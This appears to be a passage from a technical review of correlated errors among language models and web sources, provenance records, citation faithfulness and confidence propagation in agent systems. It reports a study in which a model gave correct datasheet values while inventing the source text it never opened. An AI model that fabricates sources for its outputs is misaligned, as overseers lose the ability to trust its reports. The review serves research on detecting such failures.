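CHARM's fact verifier compares each output with the top three search results, on the assumption that an error in one result will stand out against the others. People reason in the same way when they trust an answer because several websites or models give it. How strongly such agreement supports a claim depends on whether the sources could have made their errors independently.

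Suppose two websites each give the wrong population for one city in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same city only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second site copies the first, both are wrong 10% of the time, and reading the second site adds nothing. Between these extremes, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each site's error rate and ρ is the correlation of their errors, which is 0 for independent sites and 1 for copies. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, both sites are wrong 5.5% of the time.

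Two sources that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but a population figure can be wrong in many ways, so two independent mistakes will seldom produce the same number. If ten pages all give City B's population as 240,000, either the figure is right or the pages probably got it from the same source.

### Counting independent opinions

Correlation also limits what a larger group can add. If every pair among *n* opinions has the same correlation ρ, together they are worth

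*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With *n* independent answers, the share of right answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as reducing the number of answers.

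For 30 opinions with a correlation (ρ) of 0.591, the effective number is 30/18.14, or about 1.65. Adding more opinions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.69 here.

The correlation of 0.591 comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied between answers.

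For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Averaging several answers from one model can reduce only the other 9.4%, so 30 answers from the same model were equivalent to about 1.10 independent ones. Answers from different models were less correlated (0.591), which gives the figure of 1.65 independent answers.

Both effective numbers come from the formula, so they can't confirm it, but the measured errors allow a rough check. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than using five copies of each model. Given the two correlations, the formula predicts a reduction of about 15% in the root-mean-square error. The study instead measured the average absolute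 error with a cap, so the figures need not match, but the formula does not seem to understate the benefit of mixing models.

The formula also leaves out any error that all the models share on average, because ρ describes only how errors vary around their mean. In the main runs, the average error of all 15 models was positive, so they tended to overestimate, and averaging their answers does not remove that. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

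Discussion made the agents agree without making them much more accurate. Agents in teams of five read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, the spread of answers within teams had fallen by 93%, but the part of the error due to the question itself had hardly changed. In a second set of runs, some agents saw only their own previous answer before revising. They improved about as much as agents that saw their teammates' answers, but their answers spread further apart. Counting votes after a discussion can therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

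These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and answered with their thinking modes off, so the correlations may differ for the strongest current models.

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. It used answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

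Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models that are both wrong, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of the errors and two others attract 20% each, two models that err independently will choose the same option in 44% of the cases where both are wrong, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. However, for someone who relies on agreement as evidence, a wrong option that attracts both models does as much harm as any other shared cause of error.

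More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In a regression on the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average were about 14 percentage points more likely to agree than an average pair. Having the same developer added only two points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added about five points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

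This may be partly because accurate models make most of their errors on questions with an especially plausible wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both give the true answer would be counted as agreeing on a wrong one.

Correlated errors can also bias one model's grading of another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted mistakes they shared with the grading model as correct.

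The 60% agreement appears to conflict with a result from Tan and colleagues. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time, Llama3.1-70B consistently gave that wrong answer on only 9.6%. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Kim and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | Both models are wrong | The first model is consistently wrong, and the second may be right |
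| Answers | Multiple choice | Free text, compared by meaning |
| What counts as a shared error | Both choose the same wrong option | The second model also gives the same wrong answer consistently |
| Result | 60% and 42% | 9.6% |

Suppose one model answers 100 questions incorrectly. A second model gets 60 of them right, and 24 of its 40 wrong answers match the first model's. The models agree on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, but the second repeats only 24% of the first model's errors.

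Kim and colleagues also report how often two models agreed on questions that at least one of them got wrong. On both leaderboards, pairs from different developers agreed on about 24% of these questions on average. The share of one model's errors that the other repeats must be at least that high, because it excludes questions that only the other model got wrong. So the choice of questions explains much of the gap between 60% and 9.6%.

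The other differences could explain the rest. Free-text answers can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers, and Tan and colleagues counted a match only if the second model was also consistent. Their second model was five times as large as the first, so it probably got more of the questions right. The 9.6% figure also comes from only one pair of models.

For a developer who wants a second model to check the first, a more useful measure is the share of the first model's errors that the second confirms. In the earlier screening example, a model repeated 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an error rate of 4.7%. If a second model confirmed 700 of the right answers and 9.6% of the wrong ones (about four), the error rate among confirmed answers would be 0.6%. If it confirmed 24 of the wrong answers instead, the rate would be 3.3%.

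A second model helps much less when both models read the same retrieved page. Two models that would give different populations for City B from learned knowledge may both copy 240,000 from the old page.

### What can a vote recover?

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered from learned knowledge alone. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

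That conclusion is too strong. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points above their average of 74.6%. It may have fallen short of the best model partly because Command R got only 57.7% right, yet its vote counted as much as Gemini's. A developer who knows which model is best should use that model, but one who doesn't would do better with the vote than with a randomly chosen model.

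At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. But each question had four options, so 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The models lacked the information they needed to answer some questions. The hardest questions included two about a resolution missing from the prompt and one about a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Adding more votes does not supply missing information, just as it would not supply City B's current population.

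Voting can work better when answers are open-ended. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers may differ from one another while right answers match. If 40% of answers are right and no single wrong answer gets more than 15% of the votes, the right answer wins without a majority.

The answer a model gives most often can be wrong. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which state in logic what a program must do. One task asked for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 attempts, only five were right and eight contained the same mistake, which allowed −1 even when such a position existed, so choosing the most common specification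 selected a wrong one.

Several models from one family can also outvote the rest while adding little information. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, proposes voting within each family first and then between families. Eight related models with an error correlation of 0.9 are worth only about 1.1 independent opinions, but they get eight votes in an ordinary count. The two-stage vote helps only if, among other conditions, each family is usually right and the families differ in size.

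Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that related models did, but Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect this in their estimates. On Colombian law, models' answers resembled those of similarly accurate models more than those of models from the same developer. But that comparison included correct answers, so accurate models would look alike even if they shared no mistakes.

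### Do different checkers miss different errors?

If copies of one model share their mistakes, a checker that works differently might catch what they miss. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) tested a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes, each of which must be supported by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Separate calls to a language model check whether that support justifies the whole change. An assumption that could go unnoticed in ordinary prose should then appear as an unsupported change.

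Theoria and two models, Claude Opus and a version of GPT-5.5 called Codex, checked the same answers to 185 expert questions, and 30 of those answers were wrong. The two models each read a whole solution and scored their confidence in it. When each of the three accepted 105 answers, Theoria and Opus each accepted eight wrong ones and Codex accepted seven.

Saldivar and Slivinski emphasise how little these errors overlapped. Theoria and Opus shared two, about as many as expected by chance if each independently let through eight of 30 wrong answers (8 × 8 / 30 ≈ 2.1). But Codex shared four errors with Theoria and also four with Opus, so these small numbers don't show that a different kind of checker helps more than a different model of the same kind.

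Combining the checkers did make acceptance more reliable. All three accepted 67 answers, of which 65 were right (97.0%), compared with 91% to 93% for each checker alone. Some of this gain probably comes from accepting fewer answers, which a stricter threshold on one checker could also achieve. Two wrong answers passed all three checks. (The paper also claims that no problem defeats two methods, but its own list contains six that do.)

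A second experiment shows the effect of the format more clearly, because both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search. The researchers planted one error in each of 95 proofs. Theoria's step-by-step judges caught 90 of the errors, and a judge reading the whole proof caught 79. The largest difference was on hidden premises, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors.

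Theoria caught 12 errors that the whole-proof judge missed, and missed only one that the judge caught. Both missed another four errors, although fewer than one shared miss would be expected if their misses were independent.

Dai and colleagues changed the form of the answer instead of the checker. For each task, their system builds two formal languages designed to give a specification a different structure in each. The same model writes the specification in both languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver program proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

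This made matching mistakes less common but did not eliminate them. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench. Both languages contain pieces of the model's first attempts, so a misunderstanding in those attempts can carry over into both versions.

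Requiring agreement also left most tasks without an accepted specification. The method accepted one for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for choosing the most common answer. The specifications it accepted were more often correct.

In one case, comparing specifications in the two languages revealed an ambiguity that a vote would have hidden. The task did not specify what the program should do with an empty word. Eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "false", while all ten in the other required "true". With repeated attempts in only one language, the answer would have seemed settled.

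### Many pages, one origin

Documents can share errors, just as models can. If nine websites copied City B's population from a tenth, their errors have a correlation of 1 and the ten pages are equivalent to one source. If the ten pages draw on three separate population counts, they are equivalent to at most three sources.

Circular citation makes the copying harder to see. Suppose a news article takes the figure of 240,000 from the old page, an encyclopedia cites the article, and a revised version of the old page then cites the encyclopedia. A check of faithfulness would pass because every page now cites a page that contains the figure, even though nobody has counted the population again.

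An AI system's published answer can enter this loop when a later search retrieves it. Even AI-written pages that don't copy one another may contain the same mistake, because the models that wrote them can make correlated errors.

AI-written text is now common enough for this to matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI had generated or edited text on just under a quarter of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) examined 10,232 of the sites that Bing returned in searches for 2,000 titles of how-to articles, and classified about 10% as mostly AI-written. It found no significant sign that Bing ranked these sites lower.

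The same method classified 4.3% of a random sample of websites as mostly AI-written. The researchers think the difference suggests that searches show people more AI-written sites than random browsing would. But the random sample went back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and how-to topics may attract more AI-written pages than others. Neither study measured how many of the pages were false or copied, so they show how much opportunity there is for circular sourcing but not how often it misleads a system.

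Shared mistakes can help reveal copying. Suppose two websites list the populations of many cities, each with 5% of its figures wrong, and independent mistakes about the same city match 1% of the time. For any given city, independent sites would give the same wrong figure with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.000025. If one site copied everything from the other, the probability would be 0.05, which is 2,000 times as high. A shared correct figure is only about 1.05 times as likely with copying (0.95 against 0.95²), so it is almost no evidence about whether the sites are independent.

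Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement this close is hard to explain unless the models are connected.

This test works only if someone knows which figures are wrong, and we don't know whether City B's figure is wrong. Shared mistakes about other cities could show that two sites are related, but not that both took City B's figure from the same place. An outdated figure complicates the test further, because two sites may have taken 240,000 from the same old census without copying each other. They would still count as one source for City B's population, and only a record of where each site got the figure could show that.

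## What can provenance tracking detect, and what does it miss?

Provenance is a record of the sources, tool calls and earlier claims that a claim came from. If ten websites recorded where they got City B's population, a reader could see whether the figure goes back to one census or to several. In a compound system, a reader can use the same kind of record to trace a wrong answer back to the page that caused it.

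### What a provenance record holds

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web page or a number. An activity, such as a search or a calculation, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. The term "agent" here covers people, organisations and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

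Named links join the nodes. "Used" connects an activity to an entity it took in, and "was generated by" connects an entity to the activity that produced it. "Was derived from" connects an entity directly to an earlier one, while other links connect entities and activities to the agents responsible for them. In the hospital example, the main activities and entities are:

| Activity | What it used | What it generated |
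|---|---|---|
| Search | The question | Copies of the retrieved pages, including the old page on City B |
| Calculation for City A | 1,200 beds and 400,000 people | 3.0 beds per 1,000 |
| Calculation for City B | 900 beds and 240,000 people | 3.75 beds per 1,000 |
| Comparison | Both ratios | "City B is better supplied" |
| Writing | The comparison and the page links | The answer |
| Saving | The comparison | The saved note |

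The links lead back from the saved note, through the comparison and the ratio of 3.75, to the figure of 240,000 and the page that contained it. They also lead forward from the page to everything that depends on it.

The record has to identify the version of each page. In W3C's document, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can count as two entities. Likewise, the page the system retrieved and the same page after a correction next month are two entities. If the record holds only the web address, an investigator may open the link, see the corrected figure of 360,000 and wrongly conclude that the model misread the page.

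The standard also warns that a "used" link does not prove derivation. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. W3C lets whoever makes the record decide when one entity derives from another. That decision is easy for the calculator's result, which depends on both inputs, but much harder for a single sentence that a model writes after reading five pages.

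### Prompts, responses and tool calls

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the standard to AI agents. Prompts and responses become entities, and calls to models and tools become activities. The record links each model call to its prompt, its response and the model used, including the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool call depends on a model's response, the record also links the two calls. Programmers add a marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software records inputs and outputs automatically.

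Souza and colleagues built provenance tracking for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model uses sensor data to predict the results of several possible settings, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one of those settings. That choice informs the choice for the next layer, so one error can affect the rest of the print.

One of their example queries traces where erroneous data came from and how it spread. It starts at a faulty decision, follows the links back through the model's response and the physics results to the sensor data, and then follows them forward to later layers. Someone has to find the faulty decision before the query can be used. The backward search may also do little to narrow down the source of the error, because each decision uses the one before it, so the links from the thousandth layer lead back through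 999 earlier decisions.

In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, but they did not measure how often a query leads to the real cause of an error.

### How a database computes provenance

A database can determine exactly which facts a result depends on, because each of its operations follows a fixed rule. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses those rules as algebra. Each row of a table gets a label, such as *x*. If an operation combines two rows, the result gets the product of their labels. If a query reaches the same result in more than one way, the result gets the sum of the labels from each way. These labels form a semiring, a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the familiar rules but need not allow subtraction.

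In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011), multiplication stands for the joint use of facts and addition for alternative uses. The value 1 marks a fact that is always available, and 0 marks one that is absent.

Suppose *x* is the row that gives City B's population as 240,000. A health ministry's table (*y*) and a hospital directory (*z*) both give the city 900 beds. A query can then calculate 3.75 beds per 1,000 from *x* and *y* or from *x* and *z*, so the label of the result is

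*x*·*y* + *x*·*z* = *x*·(*y* + *z*)

Setting all three labels to 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive the ratio, so the ratio appears to have two supports. Setting *y* to 0 removes the ministry's table and leaves *x*·*z*, so the ratio can still be derived. But setting *x* to 0 makes the whole expression 0, because the two derivations share a single source for the population, even though their sources for the beds are separate. If the second derivation had used a different population row, *w*, the label would have been *x*·*y* + *w*·*z*, and removing *x* would have left *w*·*z*.

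The shared row also affects how likely the ratio is to survive review. Suppose reviewers examine the three sources independently, and *x* has a 60% chance of passing while *y* and *z* each have a 90% chance. Because both derivations need *x*, the probability that at least one survives is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²), or about 59%. Each derivation survives with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so treating the two as independent would give 1 − 0.46², or about 79%.

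Green and colleagues give an example in which two results depend on the same rows, *r* and *s*, so a plain list of contributing rows would be identical for both. The first result has the label 2*r*² + *r*·*s* and the second has 2*s*² + *r*·*s*. If *r* turns out to be unreliable, the first result loses all its support, but the second can still be derived from *s* alone. They also prove that a database needs to compute such a label only once, because substituting new values into it gives the same result as rerunning the query with those values. *ProvSQL* (2025) applies the approach to SQL, the usual language for database queries, with algebra that goes beyond ordinary semirings.

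### Why the method fails for a language model

A language model has no rule for identifying which part of its context produced a claim, because it computes each token from the whole context and its weights together. A cautious system could multiply the labels of everything in the context, but this would treat each claim as depending on every source, including those the model didn't use. With 50 pages in the context, one bad page would cancel the support for every claim the model wrote after reading it.

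Even that product would leave out learned knowledge. If *m* stands for what the model learned about City B in training, and the model could have taken the population from either the page or memory, the label would be *x* + *m*. Setting *x* to 0 leaves *m*, so the figure still seems to have support, but nobody can inspect *m*. If the model learned the figure from the same old page, *m* is not a real alternative.

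When a claim comes from a model's learned knowledge, a provenance record can identify the model, but usually not the document it learned the claim from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where models' data comes from, explains that training turns text into numerical parameters that do not link back to the text by default. The developers of leading models also keep much of their training data secret. A system can still mark such a claim as having no recorded source and then search for one.

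### Available, cited or used

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, classifies links by how they enter the record. The software that runs the agent can log some links directly, such as which page entered the context. The agent declares others, for instance by adding a citation, and the survey ranks these as the weakest. Influence usually has to be inferred, for example by running the agent again with a page removed or changed.

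| Evidence | Who or what supplies it | What it shows about City B's old page |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the context | The software that runs the agent | The page was available when the model wrote 240,000 |
| Citation | The model | The model linked the figure to the page |
| Rerun with an altered page | A tester | Whether the figure changes when the page does |

None of this shows that the page justifies the claim. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support because a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting it.

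The difference between citing a source and using it matters when someone tries to correct an error. If the model took 240,000 from learned knowledge and then linked to the old page because it contained the same number, correcting the page may not change later answers. The model could repeat the figure and link to some other page.

### Do citations reflect real use?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on questions that a model had answered with a number from the retrieved passages, usually a year. They replaced that number everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had relied on learned knowledge if it gave the original one.

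The smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) drew 1.2% of its claims from learned knowledge, and the largest (14 billion) drew 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still had a citation, about the same proportion as claims that came from the passages.

These rates depend on the size of the change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the false year differed from the true one by two to five years, and 17.6% when it differed by 120 to 200 years. In 140 cases, the same model gave both numbers and objected to the source. These cases were counted as uses of the passages in the 13.3% rate. Without them, the share from learned knowledge would be 20% (56 of 280).

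The first version of the experiment roughly doubled the rates in error because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the original year. If a model took the year from the title, it was using retrieved material, but the experiment counted the answer as learned knowledge.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect these claims without having the model write a new answer. They used a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance on any of the six models. This poor result reflects the program's weakness with altered numbers. The researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so none of the passages cited for these claims contained it, and a checker that simply compared the numbers would have found the mismatch. The researchers instead argue that a model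 answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check finds agreement. That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it can't explain the result of this test.

The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. They reached an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but they mostly measured whether the model could produce the number without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. At best, 45% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues' detector flagged came from learned knowledge, so more than half of its warnings were false.

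Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

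The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The combined Wikipedia figure is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight than to Khan and Bhuyan's summary of about one citation in seven.

They interpret these as unfaithful citations, but the experiment shows only that the citations that moved depend at least partly on matching words. It does not prove that the model ignored the article it first cited. A citation that stays in place may also belong to an answer the model already knew. The rate is therefore better evidence that citations are fragile than of how many are unfaithful.

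Training a model to find correct answers did not make its citations more stable. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On the first Wikipedia-based set, the agents' citations moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it might have missed a small improvement.

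Both experiments used fairly small open-weight models, so the rates may differ for current leading models. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead examines the model's internals. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values during one run with values from another, to find the components that affect citations. Changing those components can add a missing citation or suppress an unwarranted one, but this does not by itself show which document produced the answer.

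### Rules that check the tool record

Logs of tool calls are more reliable than citations because the software writes them as the calls happen. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a failure that only such a log revealed. Their agent extracts values from the datasheets of electronic components. The usual test, which they call fidelity, is whether an extracted value matches the datasheet. A Qwen model passed this test without opening the datasheet, because a setting meant to keep its answers in the right format had blocked the token that begins a tool call. The model gave the correct values but invented the source text.

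Ye and Lin wrote two rules based only on which tools a run called. One flags a run that never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags a run that opened it but never searched its full text or extracted a table, since checking the value again would require one of those tools.

The test of the rules used two runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each of 25 datasheet claims. One run lacked the tools for opening the datasheet, and the other lacked the tools for a second look. In both, the final value was then set to one that matched the datasheet. The rules detected all 50 of these planted failures, while the fidelity score detected none.

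The test's design guaranteed both results. The researchers had made the value in each failure correct, so the fidelity check could not catch it, and the rules flag exactly the calls that the researchers had made impossible. Ye and Lin acknowledge that the rules' perfect score follows from the design. The test shows that the two checks measure different things, but it does not show how many real failures the rules would find.

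The absence of false alarms is more informative. The rules flagged none of the 207 ordinary runs that had passed the fidelity test. But these runs covered only the same 25 claims, so the results are compatible with false alarms on up to about 11% of claims. The rules have not yet found a failure in live use, and a person found the original one by reading the log.

In another experiment, the agents kept their tools, but every tool call returned empty text in some runs and text from a different component's datasheet in others. Claude and GPT-5.1 gave an answer in only eight of 100 runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six accurately repeated information from the wrong datasheet. For example, Claude answered a question about a light sensor's operating temperature by copying a row about a motor driver. The rules could not catch these runs, because the agents had called all the expected tools.

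Searching the intended datasheet for the text an agent quoted did catch this kind of error. Of the runs with the wrong datasheet, 11 stored a quotation, and none of those quotations appeared in the intended datasheet. This check works only when the right document is known. The old page on City B would pass it, because it is about the right city and contains the figure.

Ye and Lin also used a laboratory device with physical sensors to test whether the datasheets were true. The device could confirm only two of the 37 claims, and both checks were weak, such as whether the measured air pressure lay within a sensor's stated range. When they changed the range in the datasheet to exclude the measured pressure, Claude copied the altered range correctly. Its output still had a passing fidelity score but failed the physical test. A measurement from outside the documents exposed this error, which is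 the same kind as the hospital error.

### What a good record reveals

The table assumes that a system logs every search, tool call and saved claim, and keeps a dated copy of each page.

| Problem | How the record can reveal it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing support | A claim has no link to a page or tool result | The linked page may not support the claim |
| Skipped tool | The answer contains a ratio, but there was no calculator call | The agent may call the tool and ignore its result |
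| Outdated source | The page's publication date is too early | The page may have no date, like the one on City B |
| Common origin | Several pages lead back to the same census | Most websites do not record where they copied a figure |
| Affected conclusions | Links lead forward from a bad page to later claims | Links that depend on influence may be missing or wrong |
| False source, correctly used | Nothing in the record reveals it | The whole chain can be complete and accurate |

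For the last problem, provenance can only show where to check. A person who doubts the hospital answer can see that it depends on a single undated page and look for a second source. Without one, the record for a false 240,000 looks the same as the record for a true one. The claim-tracing layer for agent teams had the same weakness, since it could only compare new claims with those it had already confirmed.

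A common origin is especially hard to trace when agents repeat one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that repeated or reworded claims can look like independent evidence, and that current agent systems lack a reliable trail from a claim to its sources. If one agent stores the figure of 240,000 and two others later retrieve it, the system may seem to have three independent sources. A log of what each agent read would show that there is only one. But if the agents learned the figure from the same training data, a log of their messages would not show the connection.

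### Labels for untrusted data

A simpler form of provenance tracking records only whether data came from a trusted source. The system labels text from the open web as untrusted and gives the same label to anything it derives from that text. It can then block untrusted data from reaching a sensitive step, such as sending an email.

The semiring rules can handle such labels, with 1 for trusted, 0 for untrusted, and 1 + 1 = 1. A result that uses several facts jointly is then trusted only if all of them are, and a result with alternative derivations is trusted if at least one derivation uses only trusted facts. If the population is untrusted (*x* = 0), the ratio's provenance *x*·*y* + *x*·*z* equals 0, so the ratio is untrusted even if both bed counts come from official tables.

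Language models make these labels much less precise. Any part of the context may influence any claim, so once the model has read one web page, a strict system has to label everything it writes afterward as untrusted, even if most of it is correct. The labels also record only where data came from, so an official database that still lists 240,000 people would supply a false figure with a trusted label. They are therefore better for guarding against hidden instructions in web pages than for finding accidental errors.

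### Gaps in current systems and tests

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing evidence and actions in AI agents, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. They found that few systems both tracked provenance in detail and used it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding the cause of a failure and repairing the damage. Their comparison recorded only each system's main use, so it may undercount systems that have several.

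None of the benchmarks tested the whole chain from sources through tool calls and memory to the final claim. A system may therefore score well on separate tests of citation, tool use and memory despite errors that arise between those steps. In the hospital example, a complete test would have to check whether the record can be used to trace the saved note back to the old page, and to trace that page forward to every conclusion that needs correcting.

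The survey also found little evidence that systems protect their records against later changes. A customer or regulator who investigates a failure using the operator's ordinary log has to trust that the operator has not altered it. The review began with 15 chosen works and followed citations from there. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the works they could reach this way, so systems that fill these gaps may already exist. Of the 71 works covered, 17 had not been peer reviewed.

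## How can the spread be limited and its effects undone?

A provenance record can show that the hospital answer depends on one undated page, but someone still has to decide that the page is doubtful, check it, and then withdraw whatever depended on it.

### How doubt disappears between steps

Suppose the first agent estimates that City B most likely has 240,000 people but could have 360,000. If its message says only "City B has 240,000 people", the next agent receives the figure without the uncertainty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. Later components rely too heavily on a fragile decision because it reaches them as a clean, valid-looking result. They argue that this happens but do not measure how often.

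Adding a confidence score to the message helps only if the score keeps its meaning. Xia and colleagues describe three ways this can fail. In semantic drift, the number is taken to mean something else, as when agreement among nine of ten answers is read as a 90% chance of being right. In object drift, a score for one thing is applied to another, as when a score for how well a page matches the question is treated as a score for whether the answer is true. In role mismatch, a component uses a score for a decision it can't support, such as using a score meant for ranking pages to decide whether to accept an answer. Xia and colleagues recommend recording what each score is about, whose uncertainty it expresses and what decision it is for.

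Even a well-labelled confidence score omits the alternatives. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that City B's population is 240,000. If the other candidate is 250,000, City B has 3.6 beds per 1,000 people and still comes out ahead, but if it is 360,000, City B has 2.5 and falls behind. A list of candidates would preserve this difference, but it is harder to pass between components that expect a single number.

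Confidence scores for single steps are also a poor guide to whether a whole run will succeed. A score is calibrated if, for example, claims with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one toss of a fair coin decides whether two steps succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated score for each, and multiplying the scores gives 25% for the run. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. When several steps use the same false premise, their outcomes are linked in a similar way.

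Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in the runs, and averaging over all the steps hid it.

### Passing doubt to the next agent

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates how one agent's output affects the next agent's risk of error. Its method, IE-Prop, uses the record of a finished run, while REPA makes its predictions before a run.

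Suppose an analyst rejects a researcher's figure. If the figure was wrong, the rejection makes the analyst less likely to be wrong, and if it was right, more likely. IE-Prop therefore learns two effects for each exchange:

log-odds that the receiver is wrong = *b* + (1 − *r*) × δ₀ + *r* × δ₁

Here *b* is the evidence from the receiver alone, such as its stated uncertainty, and *r* is the estimated probability that the sender is wrong. A small neural network takes the task, both agents' roles and both outputs as input, and produces δ₀, the effect if the sender is right, and δ₁, the effect if it is wrong. For the analyst, let *b* = −1, δ₀ = 2 and δ₁ = −1. If the researcher has a 60% chance of being wrong, the analyst's log-odds of being wrong are −0.8, a 31% risk. If the researcher's risk rises to 90%, the analyst's falls to 15%. The analyst's risk then serves as *r* for any agent that reads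 its report.

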